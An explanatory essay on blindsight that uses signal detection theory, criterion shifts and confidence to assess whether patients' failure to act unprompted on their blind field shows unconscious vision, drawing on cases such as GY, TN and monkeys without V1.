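# Response criterion and confidence as explanations of why blindsight patients do not act unprompted

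## What blindsight is, and how willingness to respond differs from ability to detect

Blindsight is the ability of some people with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1) to respond correctly, more often than chance would predict, to things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. V1 lies at the back of the brain, and most signals from the eyes pass through it before reaching other visual areas. The left V1 serves the right half of the visual field and the right V1 serves the left half, so a person who loses one of them goes blind on the opposite side in both eyes. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues named the condition in 1974, after working with a patient, DB, who said he saw nothing on his left but could tell an X from an O there when they made him guess. According to Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, the surviving ability probably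 depends on pathways that bypass V1 and run from the eye through structures deep in the brain to other visual areas.

Researchers have studied one patient, GY, more than any other. A traffic accident when he was eight led to a haemorrhage that destroyed nearly all of V1 in his left hemisphere. A small portion survived at the very back, where the brain handles the centre of gaze. It spares a central patch of vision 3 to 4 degrees across, according to *Changes in peri-calcarine cortical thickness in blindsight* (Georgy, Lewis and colleagues, 2020). By his own account, GY sees nothing in the rest of his right visual field. He told a television interviewer, "I've lost all the vision to my right" (quoted by the philosopher Ian Phillips in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, 2021), and recalled walking into lamp-posts as a boy. His results on perimetry, the standard clinical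 test of the visual field, are consistent with his account. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright patch, about as large as a thumbnail at arm's length, at many positions and asked GY to press a key when he saw something. He pressed for patches at the centre and along the vertical midline, but for practically none in the rest of the right half.

GY's guesses, however, are often accurate. In one experiment, a black disc flashed three times during one of two short intervals, and GY had to pick the interval. He was highly accurate for discs that he said he had not been aware of. He can also tell which way something in the blind field is moving, with close to 100% accuracy in some conditions, and can discriminate emotional expressions on faces. But blindsight differs from normal sight in more than the lack of awareness. The remaining vision is patchy, and Phillips notes that blindsight patients lack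 the perception of form and objects.

Much of the debate about blindsight is in effect about GY, who is an unusual case. Derrien and colleagues suggest that because he was injured so early in life, his brain may have been able to reorganise more than an older patient's could after a stroke. Georgy and colleagues found that the cortex around V1 in his *undamaged* hemisphere was much thicker than they would predict for a man of his age (2.70 against 1.94).

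The word "blind" is also ambiguous. As the philosopher Adam Morton pointed out in *Scotomas and the visual field* (1983), calling a region of the visual field blind could mean that the patient lacks awareness there, does not respond to stimuli there, or does not respond to some class of stimuli, and these need not occur together. It is safest to define the blind field as the region where the patient reports blindness, because whether that report is correct is in dispute.

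### What the patients do not do

If GY used what he can guess in everyday life, few people would call the ability unconscious. The common view, which Phillips finds in Dehaene and Naccache, Lamme and many others, is that patients never act on the blind field spontaneously and show the ability only when an experimenter insists that they answer a question. In the best-known version, from 1986, Anthony Marcel says that a thirsty patient will not spontaneously try to reach for a glass of water in the blind field. Suppose for now that this view is broadly true. Why would someone who has the information leave it unused?

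The usual explanation for why blindsight patients do not act unprompted is that the information is unconscious. Brogaard and Gatzia, in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception* (2023), describe how this might work. When a healthy person sees something, the brain sorts the signal into categories and holds the result in working memory, where it is directly available for decisions and speech. In blindsight the brain still sorts the signal, but the result does not become directly available, and the patient can draw on it only through a forced guess. On this account, a patient does not reach for a glass in his blind field because he does not know it is there.

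Phillips argues instead that the patient does have conscious vision in the blind field, but it is so degraded and so unlike ordinary vision that he does not acknowledge it. On this view, a single conscious signal underlies all his responses, but he requires strong evidence before he will say that something is there, and the signal is almost never strong enough. The same caution would also keep him from reaching for it.

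The patient may also have the information but not trust it. When the stimulus appears, he may have a faint impression, or perhaps only an inclination to answer "left", and no reason to think that such inclinations are reliable. This explanation differs from the criterion account, although a patient might well be both cautious and distrustful. A person who trusts his eyesight may still refuse to say "yes" if false alarms have serious consequences for him, while someone who readily says "yes" when pressed may never risk anything on that answer. Distrust also does not settle whether the information is conscious, since a person can distrust either a glimpse or a hunch.

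We need to measure what a person can detect separately from what they are willing to report. Signal detection theory does this, and nearly every argument about blindsight relies on it.

### Two curves and a threshold

Take a healthy observer in front of a dim screen. On half the trials an experimenter flashes a very faint spot; on the other half the screen stays blank. After each trial the observer answers "yes, there was a spot" or "no, there was not". Psychologists call this a yes-no task. (Perimetry is a yes-no task too, as Phillips points out in *Consciousness and Criterion* (2016).)

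The spot produces activity in the visual system that varies from trial to trial, because neurons are noisy and attention drifts. Blank trials produce activity too, for the same reason. Readings from thousands of blank trials would form a bell curve, and readings from spot trials would form a second one centred somewhat higher on the scale. With a faint spot the curves overlap, so a middling reading could have come from either. Wixted (2026) stresses in *Signal Detection Theory* that an observer who reports a spot on a blank trial need not be guessing, because noise in the nervous system really did produce the activity that a spot would usually produce.

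Two quantities describe the observer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the observer cannot tell spot from blank. The response criterion, c, is the level of activity above which the observer answers "yes", measured by convention from the midpoint between the curves. An observer with c = 0 favours neither answer, one with a positive c is conservative (leans towards "no"), and one with a negative c is liberal (leans towards "yes").

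We cannot observe the curves directly, but we can recover both numbers from the answers. The hit rate H is the proportion of spot trials on which the observer says "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the proportion of blank trials on which the observer does. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

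Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. That assumption is doubtful for some tasks, and yes-no answers alone are not enough to test it.

Two people with equal ability can get different percentages of answers correct if one is more willing to say "yes". In Wixted's example from memory research, people look at faces and say whether each is old or new. One participant calls 84% of the old faces "old", and 16% of the new ones. Another calls 98% of the old faces "old", but also half of the new ones. The first scores 84% correct and the second 74%, but d′ is 2 for both, which means that their memories are equally good and they differ only in how readily they say "old".

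The criterion shifts for many reasons. Phillips lists rewards and penalties, how often the stimulus appears, the wording of the instructions, motivation, fatigue, and ideas about what the experimenter hopes to find. So a low rate of "yes" answers can mean poor sensitivity or a high criterion, and we can't determine which from the hit rate alone.

### Choosing between two intervals

Experimenters can get around the criterion by changing the question. In a two-interval forced-choice task, every trial has two intervals, one with the spot and one without, and the observer says which one had the spot. The observer picks the interval with the stronger reading, without having to decide whether either reading was strong enough to count as a spot. Someone who would have said "no" to each interval separately can still choose correctly between them.

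The size of the advantage follows from the curves. What decides the choice is the difference between the two readings. On average, the reading from the spot interval exceeds the other by d′. Each reading brings its own noise, so the difference has twice the variance of a single reading, and hence √2 times the standard deviation. The probability of a correct choice is then

Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

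The √2 also appears when the two tasks are compared. In forced choice, the person has to tell "spot first" from "spot second". The first reading minus the second averages +d′ when the spot comes first and −d′ when it comes second, a separation of 2d′. Dividing by the standard deviation of that difference, √2, gives √2 × d′. If the same signal feeds both tasks, the sensitivity computed from a person's choices between intervals should therefore be about 1.41 times the sensitivity computed from their yes-no answers. A clearly larger ratio might mean that forced choice draws on information that yes-no answers cannot use. I would not rely on the rule too heavily, though. Phillips cites an early test by Nachmias, from 1981, in which the two estimates did not fit it, and a 2008 review by Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney that found little reason to accept it in general.

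### An observer who says "no" and chooses well

Suppose d′ is 1.5, which is moderate sensitivity, and c is 2. This criterion is very conservative, but *Blindsight and visual awareness* (Azzopardi and Cowey, 1998) reports one about as high in GY.

If zero is the midpoint between the curves, the peak for blank trials is at −0.75 and the peak for spot trials is at +0.75. The observer says "yes" only when activity exceeds +2. That threshold is 1.25 standard deviations above the spot peak, and about 11% of the spot curve lies beyond it, so the observer says "yes" on about 11% of spot trials. The threshold is 2.75 standard deviations above the blank peak, so the observer says "yes" on only 0.3% of blank trials. In the two-interval task, the same observer chooses correctly with probability Φ(1.5 / √2), or Φ(1.06), which is about 86%.

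Next to an observer with the same eyes and a neutral criterion, this looks as follows.

| | Neutral criterion (c = 0) | Conservative criterion (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" when there is a spot | 77% | 11% |
| "Yes" when there is none | 23% | 0.3% |
| Correct in the yes-no task, with equal numbers of each trial | 77% | 55% |
| Correct interval in the two-interval task | 86% | 86% |

In a clinic, the conservative observer would look nearly blind. He denies seeing almost every stimulus and scores barely above chance in the yes-no task, but he is right six times out of seven when asked to choose between alternatives.

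With d′ at 1.5, an observer with a criterion of 2 says "yes" only when the activity is at least about twenty times likelier to have come from a spot than from a blank screen (the ratio at the criterion is e raised to c × d′, here e³). Such caution is strange when the answer has no consequences, and anyone who attributes it to a patient needs to explain it. But it is easy to produce on purpose. Phillips imagines paying a person $1 for every correct "yes" and charging $100 for every wrong one. With the same d′, spots on half the trials and no charge for misses, the most profitable criterion is just above 3, and a person who adopted it would acknowledge about 1% of the spots. Presumably the fines would not stop that person from experiencing the other 99%.

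### Confidence

An observer can also say how sure he is. Wixted describes confidence ratings as several criteria on the scale instead of one. When a reading lies further from the region where the curves overlap, the observer gives a higher rating and is more likely to be right.

In the two-interval task, the natural basis for confidence is the gap between the two readings. For the conservative observer, this gap exceeds two standard deviations of a single reading on about 37% of trials. He chooses correctly on 98% of those trials and 78% of the rest. If he based his confidence ratings on the gap, they would tend to be higher when his choice was correct, even though he might deny that there had been a spot in either interval.

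Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates correct responses from errors, trial by trial. It differs from how confident the person is overall. A timid observer might never rate his confidence above 2 on a ten-point scale and still give his errors a 1 and his correct choices a 2. Blindsight patients could therefore distrust their residual vision in two ways. A patient's confidence might be low throughout but still follow his accuracy, in which case he could learn which guesses to act on. If his confidence is unrelated to his accuracy, he cannot tell a good guess from a bad one, and it is fairly sensible for him not to act on any of them.

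### Telling the tilt of a line one denies seeing

Besides picking intervals, patients also name the orientation of a line or the direction of motion on trials where they say nothing was there. This seems harder to reconcile with weak conscious vision, because someone who sees which way a line runs would presumably also see that there is a line.

Phillips answers with a diagram adapted from the psychologist Neil Macmillan. An observer says whether a faint line was present and then, whatever the answer, whether it was horizontal or vertical. Activity now needs two dimensions, with evidence of a horizontal line on one axis and evidence of a vertical line on the other. Blank trials give a cloud of points around the origin, and horizontal and vertical lines each shift the cloud out along their own axis. The observer sets two boundaries. One surrounds the region near the origin, where they answer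 "nothing there". The other runs diagonally between the axes and determines which orientation they name.

The boundary for reporting a line can move without changing the diagonal boundary for judging which kind of line it was. A conservative observer moves the reporting boundary outwards until nearly all the points from real lines fall inside it and go unreported. Most of those points are still on the correct side of the diagonal.

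Suppose that each kind of line raises activity on its own axis by 1.5 standard deviations, as before, and does not affect the other axis. Suppose also that the noise on the two axes is independent, and that the observer reports a line only if activity on at least one axis exceeds the level that corresponded to c = 2 in the earlier example. He will then say there was nothing on about 89% of the trials with a line. On those trials, he will name the line's orientation correctly about 84% of the time.

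So a person can deny nearly everything and still discriminate well without any unconscious vision. That is all the example establishes. It does not show that GY or anyone else with blindsight is such a person. Consciousness appears nowhere in the arithmetic, and the same figures would come from a patient in whom activity below the threshold gave rise to no experience at all. (Some researchers do place a threshold of this sort inside perception itself, and call it a perceptual criterion.)

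Brogaard and Gatzia think the criterion account fails at an earlier point. They argue that two-interval tasks measure sensitivity independently of any criterion, so a criterion does not skew the results. They are right about the tasks, but I think this does not answer the criterion account. Both sides accept that forced choice is free of bias and rely on it to show that patients have residual sensitivity. The evidence that the patients are *unaware* comes from their saying "no" in perimetry or when an experimenter asks whether they saw anything, and a conservative criterion would distort those answers.

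### Where the criterion account came from

The idea is older than blindsight. In 1898 Boris Sidis showed people stimuli that were too dim or too far away to see comfortably. They complained that they could not see the stimuli, but guessed what they were at well above chance. Sidis took this as a sign of a second, "subwaking" self. Later psychologists, including Charles Eriksen, offered a simpler explanation, that people were guessing from a conscious impression too weak for them to be willing to report it. Modern laboratories produce a similar situation with visual masking, in which a second pattern follows or surrounds a briefly flashed target and makes it harder to see. Performance depends on the delay between the two, and at some delays people may say that they did not see the target yet still detect it very well.

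Campion, Latto and Smith gave the first full statement of this account for blindsight in *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?* (1983), as one of several objections. In their own experiments, they varied how much light could scatter from a stimulus into the healthy part of a patient's visual field, and they showed targets to people with normal vision inside the eye's natural blind spot. Scattered light alone was enough for good "blindsight" performance. Their argument about criteria did not depend on scattered light. They argued that the evidence for the patients' blindness came from yes-no tests and casual remarks, while the evidence for their success came from forced choice, so the contrast might be "no more than the effect of using different decision criteria with degraded vision".

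They also held that since forced choice reveals sensitivity above zero, the stimuli count as conscious by conventional standards. Phillips, who agrees with them about the criterion, points out that this rules out unconscious vision trivially. If any d′ above zero is awareness, no experiment could ever find vision without awareness. The opposite stipulation, that a person did not experience whatever he denies seeing, is also flawed, because then a $100 fine could end an experience by making him less willing to report it. The narrower claim that a patient's denials and accurate guesses come from one signal and a high criterion can be tested, but this requires measuring d′ and c in the same patient in both kinds of task.

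## What patients and monkeys do without being asked

The case for unconscious vision rests partly on patients' denials that they see anything, and partly on their apparent failure to use what they can detect. The response criterion seems unable to distort this second kind of evidence, because a thirsty patient who doesn't reach for a glass of water in the blind field isn't answering a question. The argument is roughly that people use what they consciously see whenever it serves their purposes, but blindsight patients never use what is in the blind field unless someone tells them to respond, so they do not consciously see it.

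Phillips quotes several versions of the claim that blindsight patients do not act unprompted on what is in their blind field, all of which Marcel's glass of water illustrates. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache wrote in 2001 that unseen stimuli "never spontaneously induce behavior, even after extensive training", although they added that this does happen in monkeys. The philosopher Tim Bayne argued in 2013 that if a patient does not spontaneously use the information, it is probably not accessible to her as a person, as opposed to some part of her visual system. Fred Dretske wrote in 2006 that the patient lacks a reason to act. Someone who sees a glass can cite it as a reason for reaching, while a patient who cannot start an action from what is in the blind field has nothing to justify doing so.

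The argument depends on the claim that blindsight patients never act unprompted, which everyday life seems to support. *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia* (Chokron, Perez and Peyrin, 2016) describes people with half-field blindness who bump into other people and obstacles on the blind side and have trouble finding objects there. But some of these people have no blindsight, so they would bump into things whether or not unconscious vision exists. Those who do have blindsight usually have a good half-field as well, and Phillips points out that they can rely on it to quench their thirst. A patient who is blind on both sides would be a better test.

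### TN's walk down a corridor

Two strokes, 36 days apart, destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of TN's brain when he was 52. In perimetry, he could not report any of the small white discs that experimenters flashed at 64 positions in front of him, according to *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input*. For *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008), Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues put obstacles in a long corridor and filmed him walking down it. De Gelder writes in Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind* that TN sidled between a wastepaper basket and the wall, went around a camera tripod and touched nothing, and that afterwards he insisted he had simply walked along the hallway.

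Phillips considers TN's walk down the corridor, on the face of it, a striking example of spontaneous and voluntary behaviour in blindsight. The experimenters did prompt the walk itself. According to a teaching page from Hanover College, they told TN that the corridor was empty and that he would not need his cane, and he reluctantly agreed. A researcher walked behind him in case he stumbled. But nobody asked him to avoid anything or to guess where the boxes were, so he made the detours unprompted.

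It is less clear whether the detours were voluntary. People adjust their steps to kerbs and puddles without deciding to, and de Gelder compares TN's walk to sleepwalking. Phillips excludes automatic corrections of a movement already under way from the kind of blindsight he is arguing about, and TN's sidesteps may well have been such corrections. If so, they refute the claim that unseen things never influence unprompted behaviour, but they do not show whether a patient can decide to act because of something in the blind field.

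Spared visual cortex seems unlikely to explain TN's walk. His strokes left some tissue intact on both sides, including parts of the lingual gyrus, a fold that borders V1 and contains some of it. But de Gelder and colleagues found no functional visual cortex with brain imaging, and according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*, extensive testing gave no sign of a working V1. The bigger weakness is that the evidence is a film of one man. Blind people can also detect large objects from the echo of their footsteps, and a second walk in the dark would be a natural control for this.

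Outside the corridor, TN uses a cane and needs another person to guide him. De Gelder says this is because TN thinks of himself as blind, and that he will depend on the cane "until he is convinced he can see without knowing it". This is the distrust explanation, and de Gelder gives it while having no doubt that TN's vision is unconscious.

### Pressing a button without a cue

In most blindsight experiments, a tone or light signals when the patient should respond. In 2010, Petra Stoerig tested whether patients could respond without one. Three men who had lost V1 on one side as adults watched a screen and pressed a button when they thought a grey disc had appeared in the blind field. In some blocks, a beep accompanied every disc and blank. In others there was no beep, and a disc could appear at any moment during a block that might last more than six minutes.

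All three men pressed more often after discs than after blanks, with or without the beep. In areas where they reported seeing nothing, the beep did not measurably change the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The beep helped only in a region where one man had some vague sight. Performance fell to chance when the discs landed on the eye's natural blind spot, which makes scattered light an unlikely explanation.

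Phillips cites this experiment against the claim that blindsight needs cueing, and it is good evidence that patients can respond without being told when. But the men still had a task. They knew that discs would appear and whether to expect them in the upper or lower half of the field, and they had been told to press at least a few times. A patient at home has no such information or instructions. The result does not favour conscious vision either. Stoerig concluded that a person can initiate a response to a stimulus with neither a cue nor awareness of it, and she based the lack of awareness on the men's reports.

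The men pressed less often without the beep in nearly every comparison. Both sides can accept this too, but it is what we would expect if a response criterion were responsible, because the beep narrows down when a disc might have appeared. Without it, there are many more moments when a press could be wrong.

GY also managed without cues. In a 1999 experiment by Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz, a target could appear at several points in a ten-second trial. At high contrast he was almost perfect whether or not a cue announced the target, but he also reported awareness on 98% of those trials. He reported awareness on 26% of medium-contrast trials and 4% of low-contrast trials, and cues helped him at both levels. They also helped with barely visible targets in his sighted field. A person may therefore need a prompt for weak stimuli in either field, so needing one is not by itself evidence of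 unconscious vision.

### Monkeys without V1

Dehaene and Naccache mention monkeys only in passing, but monkeys are an important exception. The most famous case is Helen, a monkey Nicholas Humphrey studied with Weiskrantz. She had no primary visual cortex, but she moved freely around a room full of objects without bumping into any of them. This took time, and Derrien and colleagues attribute her abilities to daily training.

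Helen avoided furniture without being prompted, and moving around a room is about as voluntary as a monkey's behavior gets. Her situation also differed from a patient's in ways that would matter if patients distrust their vision. She had no good half-field to rely on, no cane, and no doctor telling her that she was blind, and she could learn from collisions and successes which impressions to trust. What she experienced, if anything, is unknown, and a defender of unconscious vision could say that training made an unconscious signal more useful. But if training can lead to unprompted use of visual signals after the loss of V1, then the absence of such use in an untrained patient is weak evidence about consciousness.

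Monkeys with damage to one side of the brain also use the affected field when they look around. Yoshida, Hafed and Isa (2017), in *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys*, list eye movements guided by salience among the abilities that survive. Salience is how much a spot stands out from its surroundings, for instance through brightness or movement. Earlier work from the same laboratory examined these eye movements in monkeys that watched complex natural scenes without instructions about where to look. The movements are unprompted, but they are poor evidence of a voluntary act because the eyes often jump to a bright or moving thing before a person has decided anything.

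*Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* (Kato, Zeghbib and colleagues, 2021) describes a more demanding task, which tested whether monkeys could learn where a hidden area was from a cue in their affected visual field. Two monkeys that had lost V1 on one side years earlier searched a blank screen with their eyes for an invisible target area. When a monkey's gaze had stayed in the area for 30 milliseconds, a small bright rectangle appeared at the edge of the screen, in either the intact or the affected field. The monkeys had already learned that the rectangle meant juice, which followed two seconds later if the monkey kept its gaze in the area a little longer.

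With the rectangle in the intact field, the monkeys' search times fell significantly in all 20 of the sessions that the researchers analysed in full, compared with 12 of 15 with the rectangle in the affected field. When the experimenters left out the rectangle but still gave the juice, the monkeys stopped learning, because the juice alone came too late to teach them anything. They started learning again once the experimenters restored the rectangle.

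After finding a rectangle in the intact field, the monkeys stopped searching and looked elsewhere. After finding one in the affected field, they kept searching in and around the same place. Kato and colleagues conclude that the animals were either unaware of the rectangle or unsure that it had appeared. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and being unsure could reflect either a high criterion or distrust. But it does show that a signal can change an animal's behavior on later trials without stopping a search that has already succeeded. The equivalent in a patient would be getting better at a task without ever remarking that anything had happened.

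Most of these animals had months or years to adapt. Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026), in *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, tested two monkeys only three to four weeks after removing part of V1 on one side. A white dot appeared at one of 81 positions, and the monkey earned a reward by looking at it promptly. In one task, the central fixation spot stayed on, so nothing else signaled the dot's appearance, and no dot appeared in a fifth of the trials. In the other task, the spot vanished just as the dot appeared.

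The monkeys looked correctly at more than 90% of the unannounced dots in the intact field. When dots appeared in the blind region, they mostly kept staring at the centre. They moved their eyes more often when the central spot vanished, but many of the movements were late or started off in the wrong direction. This resembles patients who respond only when prompted. However, the task with the vanishing spot had no blank trials, so the cue may have made the animals readier to move without helping them tell whether a dot was there.

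The blank trials in the other task suggest that the monkeys were not simply being more cautious. If the injury had only made them more conservative, they should have moved their eyes less often when there was nothing to see. Instead, one monkey moved its eyes on 3.2% of blank trials before the operation and 6.8% after it, and the other on 0.7% before and 7.5% after. Sepe and colleagues suggest that the animals had begun to explore more. These figures cover the whole visual field, so a monkey could still have required a stronger signal from the blind region before responding. But the simplest explanation is that at this stage the signal was too weak or too slow for the animals to use. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, also found that a shift of criterion was not the whole explanation, because sensitivity was lower in a yes-no task than in forced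 choice.

### When acting is worth the risk

Unprompted use of blindsight therefore does occur, although clearly voluntary cases in human patients remain rare. In his main reply to the argument, Phillips explains this rarity by saying that voluntary action depends on a criterion, just as a verbal report does. A thirsty person will not reach for a glass if he does not think one is there. If patients are conservative when they speak, they will probably be conservative when they act.

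How conservative should they be? Suppose that reaching for a real target gains a person B, and that reaching for nothing costs him K, both compared with doing nothing. Before he consults his vision, the probability that a target is there is p. His visual system then delivers a reading, and the likelihood ratio L tells how many times likelier that reading is with a target than without one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a target is there are now

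L × p / (1 − p)

The reach has a positive expected value if these odds, multiplied by B, exceed K. So he should act only when

L > [(1 − p) / p] × (K / B)

In words, the likelihood ratio must exceed the odds against the target times the ratio of cost to benefit. Since L at the criterion is e raised to c × d′, the best criterion is

c = ln{[(1 − p) / p] × (K / B)} / d′

If a target is present one time in 20, and a mistaken reach does as much harm as a correct one does good, a person should reach only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 19. With d′ at 1.5, the criterion is ln 19 / 1.5, or about 1.96, and the person acts on about 11% of targets. GY's criterion in yes-no testing was similar, at about 1.87. Such caution is correct for someone reaching towards things that are seldom there, though it looks odd in a laboratory, where targets are common and errors do no harm.

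The table varies the circumstances and keeps the same eyes (d′ = 1.5).

| | Target present | Cost of error ÷ gain | L must exceed | Criterion | Acts on targets | Acts on nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for an object | 1 in 20 | 1 | 19 | 1.96 | 11% | 0.3% |
| The same, with a rarer object | 1 in 200 | 1 | 199 | 3.53 | 0.3% | almost never |
| Stepping around an obstacle | 1 in 20 | 1/10 | 1.9 | 0.43 | 63% | 12% |
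| Answering an experimenter | 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 77% | 23% |

A person who acted on three targets in a thousand would seem never to act. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would be a nuisance in daily life, because someone who checked his blind field once a second would reach for objects that weren't there about 11 times an hour.

A prompt changes several of these quantities at once. It raises the base rate, because the experimenter would probably not ask if there were never anything there. It makes an error matter less, because the patient has been told to guess. In forced choice it also removes the option of doing nothing, so the patient no longer needs a criterion. Patients could therefore respond when an experimenter asks and stop when the experimenter leaves, without any change in what they experience.

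The row about obstacles may also help explain TN's sidesteps. A needless sidestep takes little effort and a collision hurts, so a person should sidestep on weaker evidence than a reach would require. But TN had been told that the corridor was empty, and if he believed it, p was close to zero and he should have walked straight on. Either he did not believe it, which would explain his reluctance, or his sidesteps did not depend on what he believed.

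This reply works well for weak signals but badly for strong ones. In one condition GY picked the correct interval 98% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9. If targets appear one time in 20 and misses and false alarms are equally bad, a person with that sensitivity should act on about two thirds of the targets. If a patient ignores stimuli of that strength at home, rarity and sensible caution explain this only if such stimuli are much rarer, or false alarms much worse, than in this example. Otherwise, either his criterion is far stricter than his interests require, or he does not trust the information from his blind field. A patient who believes that his blind field is useless treats every reading as equally likely with and without a target, so L is always 1 and never reaches the 19 needed to act, however strong the signal is.

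As in the earlier examples, the arithmetic does not depend on whether the vision is conscious. So Phillips's reply shows that inactivity is poor evidence for unconscious vision, but it does not show that the vision is conscious.

### The glass of water, and things nobody acts on

All this assumes that the glass produces a usable signal, which Phillips doubts. He calls Marcel's example fanciful because blind-field vision does not provide the form perception needed to recognise a glass. DB could tell an X from an O, but Weiskrantz later found that DB performed at chance when the parts of two figures had matching orientations. He could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. GY scored 92% at saying whether a patch was red or blue, but 48% (chance) when he opened his eyes only after the patch had appeared, so he seems to have depended on its sudden appearance.

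A glass that has been sitting on a table produces no sudden visual change. If d′ for such an object is close to zero, every theory predicts that a patient will fail to reach for it, so the most quoted example in the debate cannot distinguish between the theories. TN's boxes were also motionless, but his walking would have made their images grow and shift on his retinas.

A patient who does not recognise a glass could still notice that *something* is there and turn his head to bring it into the good half of his field. A glance takes almost no effort, so the criterion for one should be low. Patients seldom seem to turn towards events on the blind side, which is a bigger problem for Phillips than their leaving their drinks alone. The collisions that Chokron and colleagues describe suggest that many do not turn, though some of those patients may not have blindsight. A careful count of head and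 eye movements at home, in patients with proven blindsight, would be better evidence than the glass of water.

Phillips also argues that spontaneous action is a doubtful mark of consciousness, because people hear the hum of a computer fan and see shadows, highlights and floaters without acting on them. This is true, and it counts against Bayne's inference from "she does not use it" to "she has no access to it". But people ignore the hum because it does not matter to them, whereas a drink matters to a thirsty person. People also usually acknowledge the hum when asked about it, while the patient denies seeing the stimulus.

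Phillips's answer to Dretske is better. When GY chooses an interval, he makes a slow, voluntary decision guided by information from the blind field. Phillips infers that this information gives GY a reason to act, even if GY would not offer it as one. Dretske could reply that GY presses a button because someone asked him to, and that the blind field only influences which one he presses. They disagree about what counts as having a reason, and more data on button presses will probably not settle that.

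### What would separate the explanations

Any test has to deal with a simple difficulty, which is that acting unprompted is a harder task than answering a prompt. Grilo (2026), in *Consciousness doesn’t do that*, summarises an argument by the philosopher Matthias Michel that applies here. Researchers often find that people cannot do something with a stimulus they do not consciously see, and infer that doing it requires consciousness. But the methods that make a stimulus invisible usually also make its signal weaker, and hard tasks need stronger signals than easy ones. The weakness may explain the failure without any help from consciousness. Michel cites Kato and colleagues' monkeys as a case where the signal stayed fairly strong and learning succeeded, apparently without awareness. (Headless cockroaches can learn from the consequences of their actions too.)

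Signal detection theory predicts that the unprompted task is much harder. The observer with a d′ of 1.5, who is right 86% of the time with two intervals, would be right only about 18% of the time if the target could be in any one of a hundred. A patient who does not know when to expect a target is closer to having a hundred intervals than two, and so is a healthy person looking for something very faint.

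A fair test would therefore compare the patient's blind field with their sighted field. The experimenter would lower the contrast in the sighted field until the patient could tell which of two intervals contained a target equally well on both sides. Targets would then appear on either side without a cue, at unpredictable moments and mixed with blanks, while the rewards and the frequency of targets varied from block to block. Kentridge and colleagues' work with GY comes closest to this design, but it did not vary the rewards.

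If a high criterion is the whole explanation, the patient should respond more often on the blind side when errors are penalized less or targets are more common. Once his criterion is the same on both sides, his unprompted responses should separate targets from blanks equally well on both. If he merely distrusts the blind side, evidence that he has been right should affect him more than the stakes do, so telling him his score should produce responses that money does not. The usual account is that the information is unavailable until someone forces a guess. In that case, higher rewards should produce more button presses on the blind side, with as many extra presses after blanks as after targets.

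That last outcome would be hard for Phillips to explain. The opposite outcome would weaken the usual account less than one might hope, because its defenders could agree with Stoerig that an unconscious signal can start a voluntary response. But they could then no longer use the lack of unprompted action as evidence that the signal is unconscious.

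## GY's answers to "was it there?" and "which interval?"

According to the criterion account, one weak signal lies behind both GY's denials and his accurate guesses. If so, his sensitivity should be the same in a yes-no task as in forced choice, after correcting for the √2 advantage of having two intervals. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey of Oxford University made this comparison in 1997 and extended it in 1998. The prediction held for moving targets but not for stationary ones.

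### One man and three tasks

GY did a yes-no task and a two-interval task with the same targets in his blind field. The 1998 experiments added a "yes or guess" task, in which he answered "yes" if he saw the target and otherwise guessed whether there had been one. Phillips says that Azzopardi and Cowey mixed blocks of this task at random with the yes-no blocks so that GY would be less inclined to guess when the question was simply yes or no. People with normal vision served as controls.

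The usual formula for d′ can mislead when the curves for targets and blanks differ in width. Suppose the target curve peaks 1.5 units above the blank curve and is 1.5 times as wide. For an observer who says "yes" above the midpoint between the peaks, the formula gives a d′ of 1.25. If he becomes as cautious as the conservative observer in the earlier example, it gives 1.92, although his sensitivity has not changed. When the target curve is narrower than the blank curve, greater caution lowers the calculated d′ instead.

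The remedy is to collect graded answers, for instance from "certainly nothing" to "certainly a target". The experimenter first counts only "certainly a target" as "yes" and calculates the hit and false-alarm rates, then counts the next grade down as "yes" too, and so on. Each step gives one point on a graph of hits against false alarms, and the points trace a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Greater caution moves an observer along the same curve, while greater sensitivity makes the curve bow further from the diagonal. The area under the curve equals the proportion of correct choices that the same readings would produce with two intervals, whatever the shape of the underlying distributions. *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau's reply to Phillips, credits Azzopardi and Cowey with doing this analysis properly.

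### How cautious GY was

GY's criterion was 1.87 in the yes-no task, but close to zero in forced choice and in the yes-or-guess task.

Azzopardi and Cowey pointed out that a difference of this size could by itself produce what looks like blindsight, if d′ is above about 1. At a d′ of 1, a person with GY's criterion would say "yes" to about 9% of targets and 1% of blanks. If half the trials contain a target, he would score 54% in the yes-no task and 76% in the two-interval task.

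The criterion is also less eccentric than it seems. Phillips sets GY beside healthy observers from a masking experiment that Anders Sand reported in 2016. Most of them were conservative too, and the worse they were at detecting the target, the more conservative they tended to be. This is what we would expect from people who try to keep their false alarms rare. For a fixed false-alarm rate F, the criterion has to be

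c = −z(F) − d′ / 2

A person who tolerates one false alarm in a hundred therefore has a criterion of 0.83 when d′ is 3, but 1.83 when d′ is 1. GY's caution may be little more than a dislike of reporting things that are not there, combined with poor sensitivity. But Michel and Lau observe that this cannot explain a difference in caution between two halves of his visual field where he is equally sensitive.

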